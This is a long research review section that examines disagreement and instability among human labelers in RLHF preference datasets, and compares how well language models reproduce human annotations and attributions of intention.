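The model's scores favored one answer almost as strongly when labelers strongly disagreed as when they agreed, and much more strongly than when labelers saw little difference between the answers. Language models trained on such scores will learn to give the answer preferred by one group of labelers as if everyone wanted it.

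Training a Bradley-Terry model on every label in MultiPref lowered the average probability it gave the answer it scored higher, from 79% to 67% on clear pairs and from 66% to 58% on ties. But the difference in scores still didn't help identify the pairs people disagreed about. Zhang and colleagues tested this by taking one sharply divided pair and one agreed pair at random and measuring how often the difference in scores identified the divided one. The ordinary reward models they trained were right between 44% and 49% of the time, while guessing would be right half the time.

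Models that predict a range of scores for each answer were better at identifying pairs of answers that divide people. One version predicts an average and a spread for each answer, and treats a pair as divisive when the spreads are large compared with the difference between the averages. It identified the divided pair 62% of the time in MultiPref and 58% in HelpSteer2, and predicted which answer people preferred as well as the ordinary models did. Another version, which predicts how many labelers would give each rating, identified the divided pair 65% of the time in HelpSteer2. Labels therefore contain some information about where people will disagree, though these models recover only part of it.

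Developers also use language models instead of people to judge answers. Zhang and colleagues tested one such judge on the MultiPref dataset, and it declared a winner about as often when people disagreed about which answer was better (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%). When people were split between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused it, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%.

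### Experts who compare research reports

Labelers who take more time and have more education might agree more often. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 people with at least a master's degree compared long reports written by AI systems. Three of them judged each of the 5,651 pairs. The guidelines instructed them to read both reports in full and suggested spending 10 to 15 minutes per pair.

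For each query, experts had to note the information requested and the intended audience, then choose the report that better met the information need. This is close to an attribution, but no real person had wanted the information. A program had generated the queries from a network of linked facts, and GPT-5 had rephrased them to sound like real users' queries. One query was about which breed of cat inspired the Cheshire Cat in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and what coat and eye colors the breed usually has.

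Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs of reports, with an average kappa of 0.412. All three agreed on 57.8%. Agreement was highest for law and regulation, with a kappa of 0.503, and science and technology, with 0.476. It was lower for daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348). If each report in a pair was equally likely to win, these kappas correspond to agreement on about 75% of the pairs about law and regulation and 67% of those about the arts.

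Lv and colleagues made the task difficult by removing poor reports and keeping only the best two for each query. Experts would probably have agreed more about a random pair. But the researchers accepted only people whose answers matched theirs on at least 80% of practice pairs, and they reviewed batches of labels with low agreement. Both measures would tend to raise the measured agreement.

If each pair has one right answer, experts who agree on 71.4% of pairs can be right on average about at most (1 + 0.714)/2, or about 86%, of them, so at least one label in seven is wrong. This accuracy ceiling doesn't apply when the right answer depends on the reader. Suppose one report on the Cheshire Cat would suit a child and the other a cat breeder. Two experts with different readers in mind can make opposite choices, and each can be right about the reader they imagined. These queries had no real user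 who could say which report she wanted. The ceiling also doesn't apply when labelers report their own taste, since everyone can be right about that.

Lv and colleagues instead treat the same figure, 71.4%, as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels. Their model writes grading criteria for each query, and in 65.7% of test pairs these criteria favored the report that most experts preferred. They conclude that the model has closed most of the gap to that bound and that its remaining errors come largely from ambiguous pairs.

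That conclusion doesn't follow, because a majority vote can be easier to predict than one expert's vote. If experts in general split about 83 to 17 on every pair, two of them would agree 71.4% of the time, but a program that always picked the more popular report would match the majority of three experts 92% of the time. The limit would be as low as 71.4% only if experts all agreed on 43% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. The true limit is between 71% and 92%, so a model that scores 65.7% could be close to it or far below it.

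### Psychiatrists who disagree on principle

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers that language models had given to invented messages about mental health. They first spent 90 minutes practicing together with a shared rubric, then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and potential for harm. Specialists who share a rubric should largely avoid disagreements that come from ignorance or haste.

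A single psychiatrist's ratings had a reliability of 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the quality being rated. The average of all three psychiatrists' ratings had a reliability of only 0.22 to 0.56. Their ratings differed most for answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Ratings deviated from the group's mean by an average of about 0.60 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for ADHD, so the psychiatrists disagreed slightly more where a bad answer could do the most damage.

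The raters agreed least about boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer stated the limits of what an AI can do. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which means they agreed less than would be expected by chance. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while Rater A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. In interviews afterward, C reported giving high marks only to answers that explicitly said they came from an AI and not a professional. For A, it was enough that an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

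The three experts also had different general priorities. A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. B worried that a safe but cold answer would make people close the chat and never seek help. C emphasized cultural context, because an answer could suit one community and be completely wrong for another. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a standard that none of the experts holds. For example, if A rates an answer 4 for boundaries and C rates it 2, the average of 3 matches neither expert's standard.

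Some of this disagreement would disappear if the psychiatrists compared answers instead of rating them. A strict rater and a lenient one can put answers in the same order, but these measures of reliability count the difference in strictness as disagreement. For boundaries, C gave nearly every answer a 2, whatever A thought of it. At least for C, this suggests a simpler pattern than the one Jafari and colleagues infer from the negative alpha, that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. Comparing answers would not remove differences in priorities. A and B would probably still choose differently between a cold answer with no risk and a warm one with a little risk.

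The study had only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it can't show how common such disagreements are among psychiatrists. Each rated every answer once, so some of the variation may come from individuals rating inconsistently. People can also find principled reasons for their ratings when an interviewer asks. C's reason is convincing because it fits 332 ratings, but for the other qualities the interviews match the numbers less closely.

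B also described a source of disagreement unrelated to clinical principles. The same answer might help one patient and harm another, so a rater has to imagine the person receiving it, and B said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Clearer rules would not remove this disagreement unless they also included more detail about the patient.

### What labelers believe the model can do

Labelers may also have to judge the abilities of the system they are training. For example, suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland, and a recording shows it handling the cliff road perfectly. Even if two labelers care equally about speed and safety, one who thinks the car will always drive that well should prefer the short road, while one who expects it to make mistakes should prefer the inland road.

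*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) includes this in a model of how people label for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is training with preference labels. The model keeps the form of the Bradley-Terry formula but scores each action by how well things will turn out if the system then behaves as the labeler expects.

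Researchers tested whether beliefs about a car's driving ability affect labels by asking people to compare pairs of videos from a driving simulator. All the driving was legal, but one car in each pair drove faster and the other more cautiously. Before labeling, one group watched the car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. People who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen the safe drive, but the effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would have made more cautious choices about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed detectably from people who had seen no video.

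The evidence is limited. Of the 259 people who took part, the researchers kept 46 in each group after excluding those who failed attention checks and balancing the groups. They counted only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. The crash might also have made people more nervous about driving in general, although their written comments suggest that it lowered their opinion of this car.

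Labelers' wrong beliefs about a system can make it perform worse after training. In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid with cliffs, using labels from artificial labelers. An agent that moved at random half the time scored −7.4 on average when the labelers were programmed with that rate, and −8.5 when they were programmed with a rate of zero. The opposite mistake lowered the score more. An agent that never moved at random scored 7.9 when the labelers were programmed with the correct rate, but only 3.5 when they were programmed with a rate of one half.

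The same thing could happen when people label answers from a language model, though nobody in these experiments did so. Two labelers could agree completely about what the user needs and still prefer different answers. One who believes that the model often gets medicine wrong may prefer the answer that sends the user to a doctor, while one who trusts the model may prefer the answer with a diagnosis.

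The problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described also arises when inferring a labeler's preferences. A vote for the cautious car could come from someone who values safety or from someone who thinks the car drives badly, and a reward model that doesn't account for beliefs will treat both votes as a preference for caution. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labelers how the current system behaves before they label. They add that the examples must be representative, because a company could use the same method to steer the labels by hiding the system's failures.

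## Whether labelers' answers are stable, and how they differ between countries

When two labelers choose different answers from a language model, their labels don't show why. One of them may have been careless or had no preference, or both may have had clear but different preferences.

### How to separate unstable answers from settled differences

Suppose labelers choose between answers A and B, and each labeler has a fixed probability p of choosing A whenever the question comes up. Someone with a firm preference has a p close to 0 or 1, and someone who picks at random has a p of 0.5. If a labeler answers twice and has forgotten the first occasion, the two answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². The average of this over all labelers is their self-consistency. Two different labelers agree with probability m² + (1 − m)², where m is the average of p. Subtracting the second expression from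 the first gives

self-consistency − pairwise agreement = 2 × (variance of p between labelers).

The variance is zero if everyone has the same tendency, and it grows as labelers' preferences differ more. The table shows three crowds that all split evenly between A and B.

| Crowd | Self-consistency | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Half choose A 80% of the time, half choose B 80% of the time | 68% | 50% |
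| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 100% | 50% |

If many people label one prompt once, all three crowds look the same. Asking each person again tells them apart.

Asking labelers the same question twice can overstate their consistency if they remember their earlier answers. Labelers can also have a real preference and still score low, since someone who chooses A three times out of four gives the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time.

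Researchers have often asked patients about their wishes more than once, but they rarely do this with labelers. In one exception, *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a labeler scored some AI-generated images again after six months. The two sets of scores had a weighted kappa of 0.54, and most changes were by a single step on the scale. That is higher than the 0.27 and 0.39 between different labelers in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, but the comparison is loose because one person scored images in the first case and many people judged text in the others. The researchers suspect that the labeler became more critical with experience, so some of the change may have come from learning rather than carelessness.

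### Similar prompts from the same labeler

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for accidental repeats in two existing datasets. In PRISM (2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and scored the models' answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

A program converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the similarity between lists, with 1 meaning identical prompts. The researchers paired prompts from the same labeler if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if the labeler's two scores were at least 15 points apart.

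| Dataset | Pairs | Inconsistent | Median labeler's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 20% | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 36% | 37% |

An appendix instead reports 43,933 pairs for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, of which 55% were inconsistent. The paper doesn't explain this large discrepancy.

Ghafouri and colleagues object to reading labels as preferences mainly because people answer questions even when they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that on some political issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave almost random answers. Other people construct a preference on the spot from whatever they notice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore argue that developers should find out whether labels express preferences before asking how to combine them. They accept that many labels do, especially when one answer is clearly better.

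To explain the inconsistencies, they examined 44 cases in PRISM where the same person had given different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. They judged that 25 of these reflected no real preference. One person, for example, gave a polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They attributed another 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. One labeler gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and may have found it balanced one time and evasive the next. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one like a genuine but unsettled view.

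### Whether the pairs really were repeats

Many of the differences in these datasets may be reasonable. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, people gave different scores to different answers, as the task required.

The same problem probably inflates the 55% in the appendix, because PRISM's participants scored several answers to one prompt. The rate is 54% for loosely similar prompts (similarity of 0.6 or above) and 55% for identical ones. If people were reacting inconsistently to similar prompts, it should fall as the prompts become more alike, so something other than the prompt must account for most of the differences.

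The 44 exact repeats avoid this problem, but the researchers selected them because the scores differed. They don't report how many exact repeats received similar scores, so these cases can't show how often labelers contradict themselves. Some of the differences may also not be contradictions, since a person who sees several answers side by side might give a plain greeting a low score next to a friendlier one and a high score next to a bad one.

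In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers themselves judged that the two prompts differed in meaning in four of these pairs. In one pair, the first prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, and the second asked what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. Labelers rated the second as more harmful by 23 points on average, which seems sensible. When Ghafouri and colleagues later classified the answers, they counted a gap of more than 15 points in the expected direction as consistent. In their first test, they had counted all of these answers, about 106, among the 240 inconsistencies.

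The researchers say the other three pairs made the same request in different words. On these, 29% of answers were more than 15 points apart and 17% were more than 30 apart. That is the best estimate of instability in the paper, though it rests on three pairs with very different results. For two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 11% of answers were more than 15 points apart, compared with 42% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The reactor requests may not be equivalent, however. Labelers gave an average score of 80 to the one that mentioned ignoring alarms and 65 to the one that mentioned maximizing power output.

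The result also depends on the cutoff of fifteen points, which is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a labeler's scores. If those differences follow a bell curve around zero, about a third of them will exceed one standard deviation, however steady the labelers are.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency pushes the results in one direction. They used another measure here, comparing how much a labeler's scores vary among prompts on one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary among randomly chosen prompts. The less consistent half of labelers by this measure rated prompts as about 13 points less harmful, and the paper reports that removing the inconsistent labelers reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But a labeler who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones will also give varied scores within a theme, so this measure may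 exclude some of the most careful labelers.

Checking whether labelers answer consistently won't catch differences in how they interpret the question. One labeler may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting. If each repeats their own answers every time, their disagreement will look like a settled difference in what they want.

### The same prompts in five countries

PRISM can't show whether people in different countries disagree about the same answers. Participants wrote their own prompts, only one person labeled the answers to each prompt, and 99% of the comparisons were in English.

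*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset that addresses these gaps. Researchers at Meta first released it in 2025. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. Labelers chose the best of four answers, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The instructions told them to rely only on their own opinion and to ignore what the company or other people might value, so the labels measure the labelers' own preferences and not the preferences they attribute to others.

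The paper gives no agreement rate for the 2,582 shared prompts. Any such rate would be hard to generalize, because the researchers made the answers differ on purpose. When a model writes four answers independently, they tend to express similar values. For a set of everyday prompts, only 15% of such groups included an answer with traditional values, compared with 60% when the researchers asked a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values". They used the second method for Community Alignment, so its labelers had more to disagree about than they would have had with ordinary answers.

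The paper's evidence on how much people vary comes from a separate survey of 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for travel tips or help with a wedding toast, and chose among four answers. One was a model's default answer, two expressed opposite values, and one balanced those values. Most sets of answers contrasted either traditional with secular values or security with self-expression. The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores to place them on a scale for each of these two contrasts.

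They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and another model judged where each answer fell on the two scales. In English, nearly all the models scored as secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the models' lowest score on both scales. The researchers conclude that people vary much more than models do.

For that comparison, the researchers excluded every case in which someone chose the default answer, because the default usually expressed secular or self-expressive values, which gave people two such answers to choose from. But the default was often the most popular choice, and people who chose it were agreeing with a model. The table shows how often people in each country chose it, and the lowest pairwise agreement this allows. Two people picking at random among the four answers would agree 25% of the time.

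| Country | Chose the default answer | Pairwise agreement, at least |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | 42% |
| Italy | 53% | 35% |
| France | 51% | 34% |
| Brazil | 45% | 30% |
| India | 35% | 26% |

Excluding the default answers also leaves little information about each person. Someone who saw 20 prompts saw about seven for each of the two scales, and after the exclusions an American's position on a scale depended on about three choices. A model's position depended on about 21 prompts. Averages of three choices vary a great deal by chance. If people had picked at random among the three remaining answer options, about 63% would have landed at or above the middle of each scale, and about 40% would have done so on both. Random choice could therefore produce a figure close to the reported 41% if the models' lowest scores were near the middle.

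People may not have chosen at random, but the survey can't show how much of the variety in their choices comes from settled values. It would help to check whether each person's choices on half of the prompts predict their choices on the other half.

People's positions on the two scales were distributed similarly in all five countries, so most of the variation was within countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompts were everyday and nonpolitical. The two scales come from surveys that ask about topics such as religion and abortion, on which countries differ more. In this survey, countries differed most clearly in how often people chose the default answer. Translation may have contributed to this difference, since the answers were originally in English.

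### Preferences generated from a survey

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) covers more countries by starting from an existing survey of values. Its authors point out that more than 40% of PRISM's participants came from the United States and Britain. They took 100 survey respondents from each of 20 countries and had language models turn the respondents' answers into about 500,000 preferences. Each consists of an invented request, an answer the respondent would supposedly prefer and one they would supposedly reject.

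The respondents never saw these requests or answers, so PLURAL can't show whether labelers' answers are stable or how often labelers agree. It does show that values differ between countries. The researchers trained a program to identify which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89% of the time from the survey answers and 78% from the generated preferences, compared with 20% for guessing. The language models that wrote the preferences had also received each respondent's demographic profile, so some of the 78% may reflect the models' stereotypes, although the researchers checked examples by hand for this.

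A program of this kind can be accurate even when the differences on each question are very small. Suppose 55% of people in one country and 45% in another say yes to each of 100 unrelated questions. On any single question, two people from the same country agree 50.5% of the time, and two people from different countries agree 49.5% of the time. But someone who counts a person's yes answers can guess the right country about 84% of the time. Knowing where labelers live may therefore help a developer predict their answers over many questions, while explaining almost none of the disagreement about any particular question.

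Agarwal and colleagues also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of the values commonly held in their country. They were therefore attributing values to their compatriots rather than giving their own preference. They tended to choose answers from models trained on PLURAL. The researchers had picked the prompts on which the two models differed most, so the effect would be harder to see in ordinary use.

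### "Which is better?" and "Is this acceptable?"

All these comparisons depend on what the researchers ask. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that making labelers pick a single winner hides agreement that several answers are acceptable. Their example is a question about when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. A labeler who must choose one date appears to reject the other, even if she thinks both are reasonable.

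Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysians judge answers to 107 prompts about local issues such as religion, work and language. Three people judged each prompt, marking each of three answers as acceptable or not. In 70% of cases they accepted more than one. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. They conclude that choosing one winner discards answers that most people support.

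The study didn't test the effect of forcing people to choose, because nobody had to. The researchers worked out the winners from the acceptances, and 44 prompts ended in a tie. People were clearly willing to accept several answers, but the 79% is weak evidence that they accepted the same ones. Overall, they accepted 65% of the answers. If each person had accepted each answer with that probability, regardless of its content or what others thought, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two answers with majority support.

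The question asked can matter a lot. Suppose 100 people judge two birthday messages for a colleague, one warm and one funny.

| Question | Answers | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Which message is better? | 50 warm, 50 funny | 49% |
| Is the warm message acceptable? | 95 yes, 5 no | 90% |
| Is the funny message acceptable? | 95 yes, 5 no | 90% |

The same people seem deeply divided on one question and nearly unanimous on the others, but their 90% pairwise agreement on the others is no better than chance, because nearly every answer is yes. To show that they agree about what is acceptable, they also need messages to reject. If the researchers add an insulting message that only five people accept, the overall acceptance rate falls to 65%, as in the Malaysian study. Pairwise agreement stays at 90%, but chance agreement falls to about 54%, so chance-corrected agreement is about 0.79.

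An even split on "which is better" could also come from two camps that reject each other's favorite message. Only 50 people would then accept each message, and pairwise agreement would be 49% on every question. A forced choice can't distinguish this case from one where nearly everyone accepts both messages. A program that has to send one message can safely send either if nearly everyone accepts both, but with two opposed camps it will displease half the people whichever it sends.

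Asking whether a message is acceptable, rather than which of two is better, can also lower agreement. If 95 of 100 people prefer the warm message to the funny one, but only half find the funny one acceptable, two of them picked at random will agree about 90% of the time on the first question and 49% on the second. Some of the psychiatrists who rated answers about mental health were stricter than others, which caused a similar problem.

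Forced choices can make labelers look unstable. Someone who likes both messages equally might choose the warm one today and the funny one next month. If she is asked only which is better, a repeat test would not distinguish her from a labeler who wasn't paying attention. If she is also asked whether each message is acceptable, she can say yes to both messages both times, and those answers will be consistent.

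## Language models as observers of people

Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, much of it about what people want and the mistakes they make. The models may therefore have absorbed the assumptions people share when interpreting each other. Armstrong's optimistic scenario, in which a few labeled examples are enough, depends on a model having something like these assumptions. A developer could then ask a model to attribute intentions and preferences instead of hiring observers, provided the model agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other.

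### Fourteen tasks with no answer key

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested 13 language models on tasks from 14 published political science papers. For each paper, the models and the three researchers, acting as human coders, sorted the same 100 texts into two categories using the same written codebook. Nobody decided which answers were correct. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely the models agreed with the coders, and compared this with how closely the coders agreed with each other.

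In the seven tasks on which the coders agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha with the coders between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven tasks, the coders' alpha was 0.28, and the same models' alpha with them was between 0.29 and 0.44. By this test, most of the models were about as good as another coder.

The researchers also recruited 165 Americans online and gave each of them one task with 20 texts. On these texts, the mean alpha with the three coders was 0.329 for the models and 0.199 for the crowd workers. Both figures are low partly because half of the texts were those on which the models had disagreed most with each other. When models split evenly on a text, they match any given coder only half the time on average.

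For two of the tasks, five political scientists with relevant expertise judged the same 20 texts. On texts where the models agreed with each other, the models matched these experts 96% of the time and crowd workers matched them 66% of the time. On the contested texts, where the models disagreed, the figures were 58% and 51%. The crowd workers did worse than the models mainly on the easy texts, which suggests that they were careless or didn't know the subject. Even two experts agreed on only 60% of the contested texts.

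Few of the 14 tasks ask what someone wants. Nine ask only what a text is about, such as taxes, gun control or a foreign adversary's politics. Four ask how the writer presents a subject, for example whether a speech treats climate change as a security threat or whether a campaign message attacks the opponent. These four involve attitudes, but mostly ones the writer states openly.

In the task closest to attributing an intention, coders had to decide whether a politician speaking in parliament was using charged language to evoke feelings. One difficulty was whether customary thanks and praise should count. People agreed least on this task. Two coders gave the same answer for 53% of the speeches, and alpha was −0.02, slightly worse than chance. When agreement is this low, a model can easily match people as well as they match each other.

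A better example comes from a further check that used other researchers' codebooks. GPT-5.5 had helped draft the codebooks for the 14 main tasks, which could have favored the models. In the further check, coders read sentences from party manifestos and decided whether each one expressed nostalgia, an attitude toward the past. The four original coders had an average alpha of 0.56 with each other. GPT-5.5 scored 0.54 with them, and Gemma 3-27B, a smaller model that anyone can download, scored 0.57.

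Clearer instructions can greatly increase agreement. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for the task about adversaries' politics, alpha between the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached similar levels of agreement with the coders. The lower figure is probably closer to how much people agree in daily life, where they judge others without a codebook.

### Why an average flatters a model

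Many studies compare a model with the average of several people and then set the result against the agreement between individuals. This is unfair to the individuals, because averaging cancels out idiosyncrasies. If any two people's ratings correlate at r, one more person's ratings should correlate with the average of n others at

r / √(r + (1 − r)/n).

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a model tracked the mean of 16 experts better than the experts tracked one another. If the experts' ratings correlated with one another at 0.25, an ordinary seventeenth expert would correlate with the mean at 0.46. A model that also scored 0.46 would look nearly twice as good as an expert, although it was no better.

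In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) warn against this mistake in their own results. They collected GPT-5.6's replies to people who were venting or asking for advice on Reddit. Two clinically trained raters judged how far 60 of these replies soothed the poster, offered another way to see the situation, or endorsed the poster's own view. To recognize endorsement, a rater has to work out what the poster thinks happened and whom the poster blames.

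Two other models, Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Sonnet 5, also rated the replies. On endorsement, the experts' kappa with each other was 0.40, while the models scored 0.63 and 0.65 with the experts' average. Chi and colleagues point out that this does not show that the models were better raters. We can estimate how well each model matched a single expert by multiplying its score by √((1 + r)/2), where r is the experts' agreement with each other.

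| Behavior | Two experts | Models with the experts' average | Models with one expert (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.67–0.72 | 0.64–0.68 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.60–0.65 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.63–0.65 | 0.53–0.54 |

The estimates are rough because they treat kappa as a correlation. They suggest that the models agreed with an expert somewhat less than another expert would on soothing and reframing, but still more on endorsement. The advantage on endorsement may not be real, because the experts' agreement of 0.40 has a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

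A fairer method is to compare each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's, then do the same for the model. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), GPT-5's ratings followed the group's average more closely than those of 29 of the 36 participants, and about as closely as the average of two randomly chosen people. Averaging several models helped only a little, perhaps because models' errors are more alike than people's.

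Models can also agree poorly with the average human rating. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and models rated traits in 300 samples of behavior from language models rather than people. The average human rating and the average model rating correlated at 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. The researchers chose samples that covered a wide range of scores, which should have raised both correlations.

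### Goals inferred from behavior

Early language models varied in how well they inferred goals. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, used stories about a game show in which a contestant, Alice, heads for one of three trophies. People and models read what she did and rated how likely she was to be seeking each trophy. Across 18 stories, GPT-4's average ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.66, and the older GPT-3.5's at 0.10. A program that used a language model only to translate each story into code, and then applied inverse planning, reached a correlation of 0.93.

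In one story, the gold trophy is two steps east of Alice, the silver three steps south and the bronze five steps south. She walks four steps south. People inferred that she wanted the bronze, since she had already passed the silver, but GPT-4 favored the silver. GPT-4 also did poorly when a key could open only doors of a different color. The human judgments used for comparison agreed more than they otherwise would have, because the researchers excluded six of the 46 participants, who had mostly disagreed with the majority.

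Ying and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, on their animations of two simulated agents pushing objects around. Its judgments of the agents' goals and relationships had a correlation below 0.6 with the distribution of human answers. The researchers' own inverse-planning model had correlations of 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships.

The researchers didn't compare the models with individual observers, but the formula for averages gives an estimate of how well a typical observer would do. Based on how closely single observers' answers correlated with each other, one more person's answers should correlate with the average of 20 at about 0.71 for goals and 0.83 for relationships. By this estimate, Gemini did worse than a typical observer on both, while the inverse-planning model did better on goals and slightly worse on relationships.

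Newer models also do poorly at recognizing intentions in moving shapes. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, clips in which one triangle persuades, mocks or deceives another. The models described what they saw, and three other models scored how much intention each description attributed to the triangles, from 0 to 5. The descriptions averaged 2.3, compared with 4.3 for non-autistic adults and 2.9 for autistic adults in a 2002 study.

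The models had a harder task than those adults, since they received each clip as a grid of 16 still frames. Four models' average scores hardly changed when the frames were in reverse order, so these models were apparently responding more to patterns in the picture than to the order of events. The comparison with adults is also inexact because people scored the adults' descriptions, and the published group averages don't show how much individual adults varied.

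One test measured whether the same nine models could work out what a speaker means. A figure called the director stands behind a table and asks for the largest block to be moved. A partition hides the largest block from the director, so the request must refer to the largest one the director can see. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models usually identified which blocks the director could see (71% correct) but seldom chose the right one to move (12%). Gemini 3.0 Pro always chose correctly, but seven of the models never did. When first asked in the prompt what the director could see, the models chose the right block 59% of the time.

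Adults make this mistake too, though less often. They reached for the hidden object 24% of the time in one experiment with a similar setup, while the models chose the hidden block 78% of the time. According to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models match people on static tests of theory of mind, but the link between their representations of others' beliefs and their actions is brittle. Models may therefore give the usual human attribution when asked but fail to use it otherwise.

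None of these experiments asked the models whether someone had made a mistake.

### Whether models reproduce human disagreement

If 70% of people think a remark was meant as an insult and 30% don't, a model can match the majority without reflecting the disagreement. Reward models do something similar when they score one of two answers as clearly better even though people are divided over which is better. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) proposes comparing the share of people who say yes with the share that the model predicts. Comparing only how divided the answers are isn't enough, because a model that predicts 80% yes when only 20% of people say yes would match the level of disagreement but get the majority answer wrong.

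In the 14 political science tasks, models tended to disagree with each other on the same texts that divided the coders. The study's figures imply that two models drawn at random disagreed on 8% to 9% of the texts on which all three coders agreed, and on 26% to 27% of the texts on which the coders split. Nakamura and colleagues therefore suggest using disagreement between models to find texts that people should review.

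But on the harder tasks, the models disagreed with each other too little to match human coders. In the seven tasks with more human agreement, two coders disagreed on 13% of texts and two models on 12%. In the seven with less, two coders disagreed on 25% of texts and two models on 15%.

When the three coders split two to one, models took the majority's side about two-thirds of the time. If each model had done so independently, with the same chance on every text, two models would have disagreed on 44% of these texts. They disagreed on only 26% to 27%, so on many texts nearly all the models gave the same answer, and sometimes it was the minority's. A unanimous panel of models is therefore weak evidence that people would be unanimous. Similarly, in the emotional support study, the two models' kappa for endorsement was 0.75 with each other, compared with 0.40 for the two experts.

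Asking one model the same question repeatedly may not show which texts people disagree about. Over ten runs with some randomness, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer at least once on 41% of the texts that had divided the coders and 11% of the others. Gemma 3-27B did so on only 2% of the texts that had divided the coders and 1% of the others, so its repeated answers were almost no help in telling the two groups apart.

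According to a summary of recent work in *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), models' answers only partly reproduce human disagreement, and the extent varies by model. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) compared majority votes by models and by people on social media posts about a US election. The votes matched well for clearly defined categories and less well for satire, which requires a reader to decide whether the author means what the post says.

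### Which people the models resemble

These experiments can't show which people's attributions the models match best. The crowd workers who read political texts and the lay raters of emotional support were all in the United States, and the people who judged Alice's goals were American or British. A model that agrees with them may agree less with people elsewhere.

The closest evidence on whose judgments of intention language models match is about preferences. In the five-country survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, Americans chose a model's default answer much more often than Indians did. This suggests that the default answers suited American tastes better, but people who prefer different answers could still attribute the same intentions to a stranger. A direct test could use the stories of theft and poisoned wells that people in ten societies have judged. Researchers could remove the details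 about whether the man in each story acted on purpose, ask models and people in each society what he intended, and see which society's answers the models match most closely.
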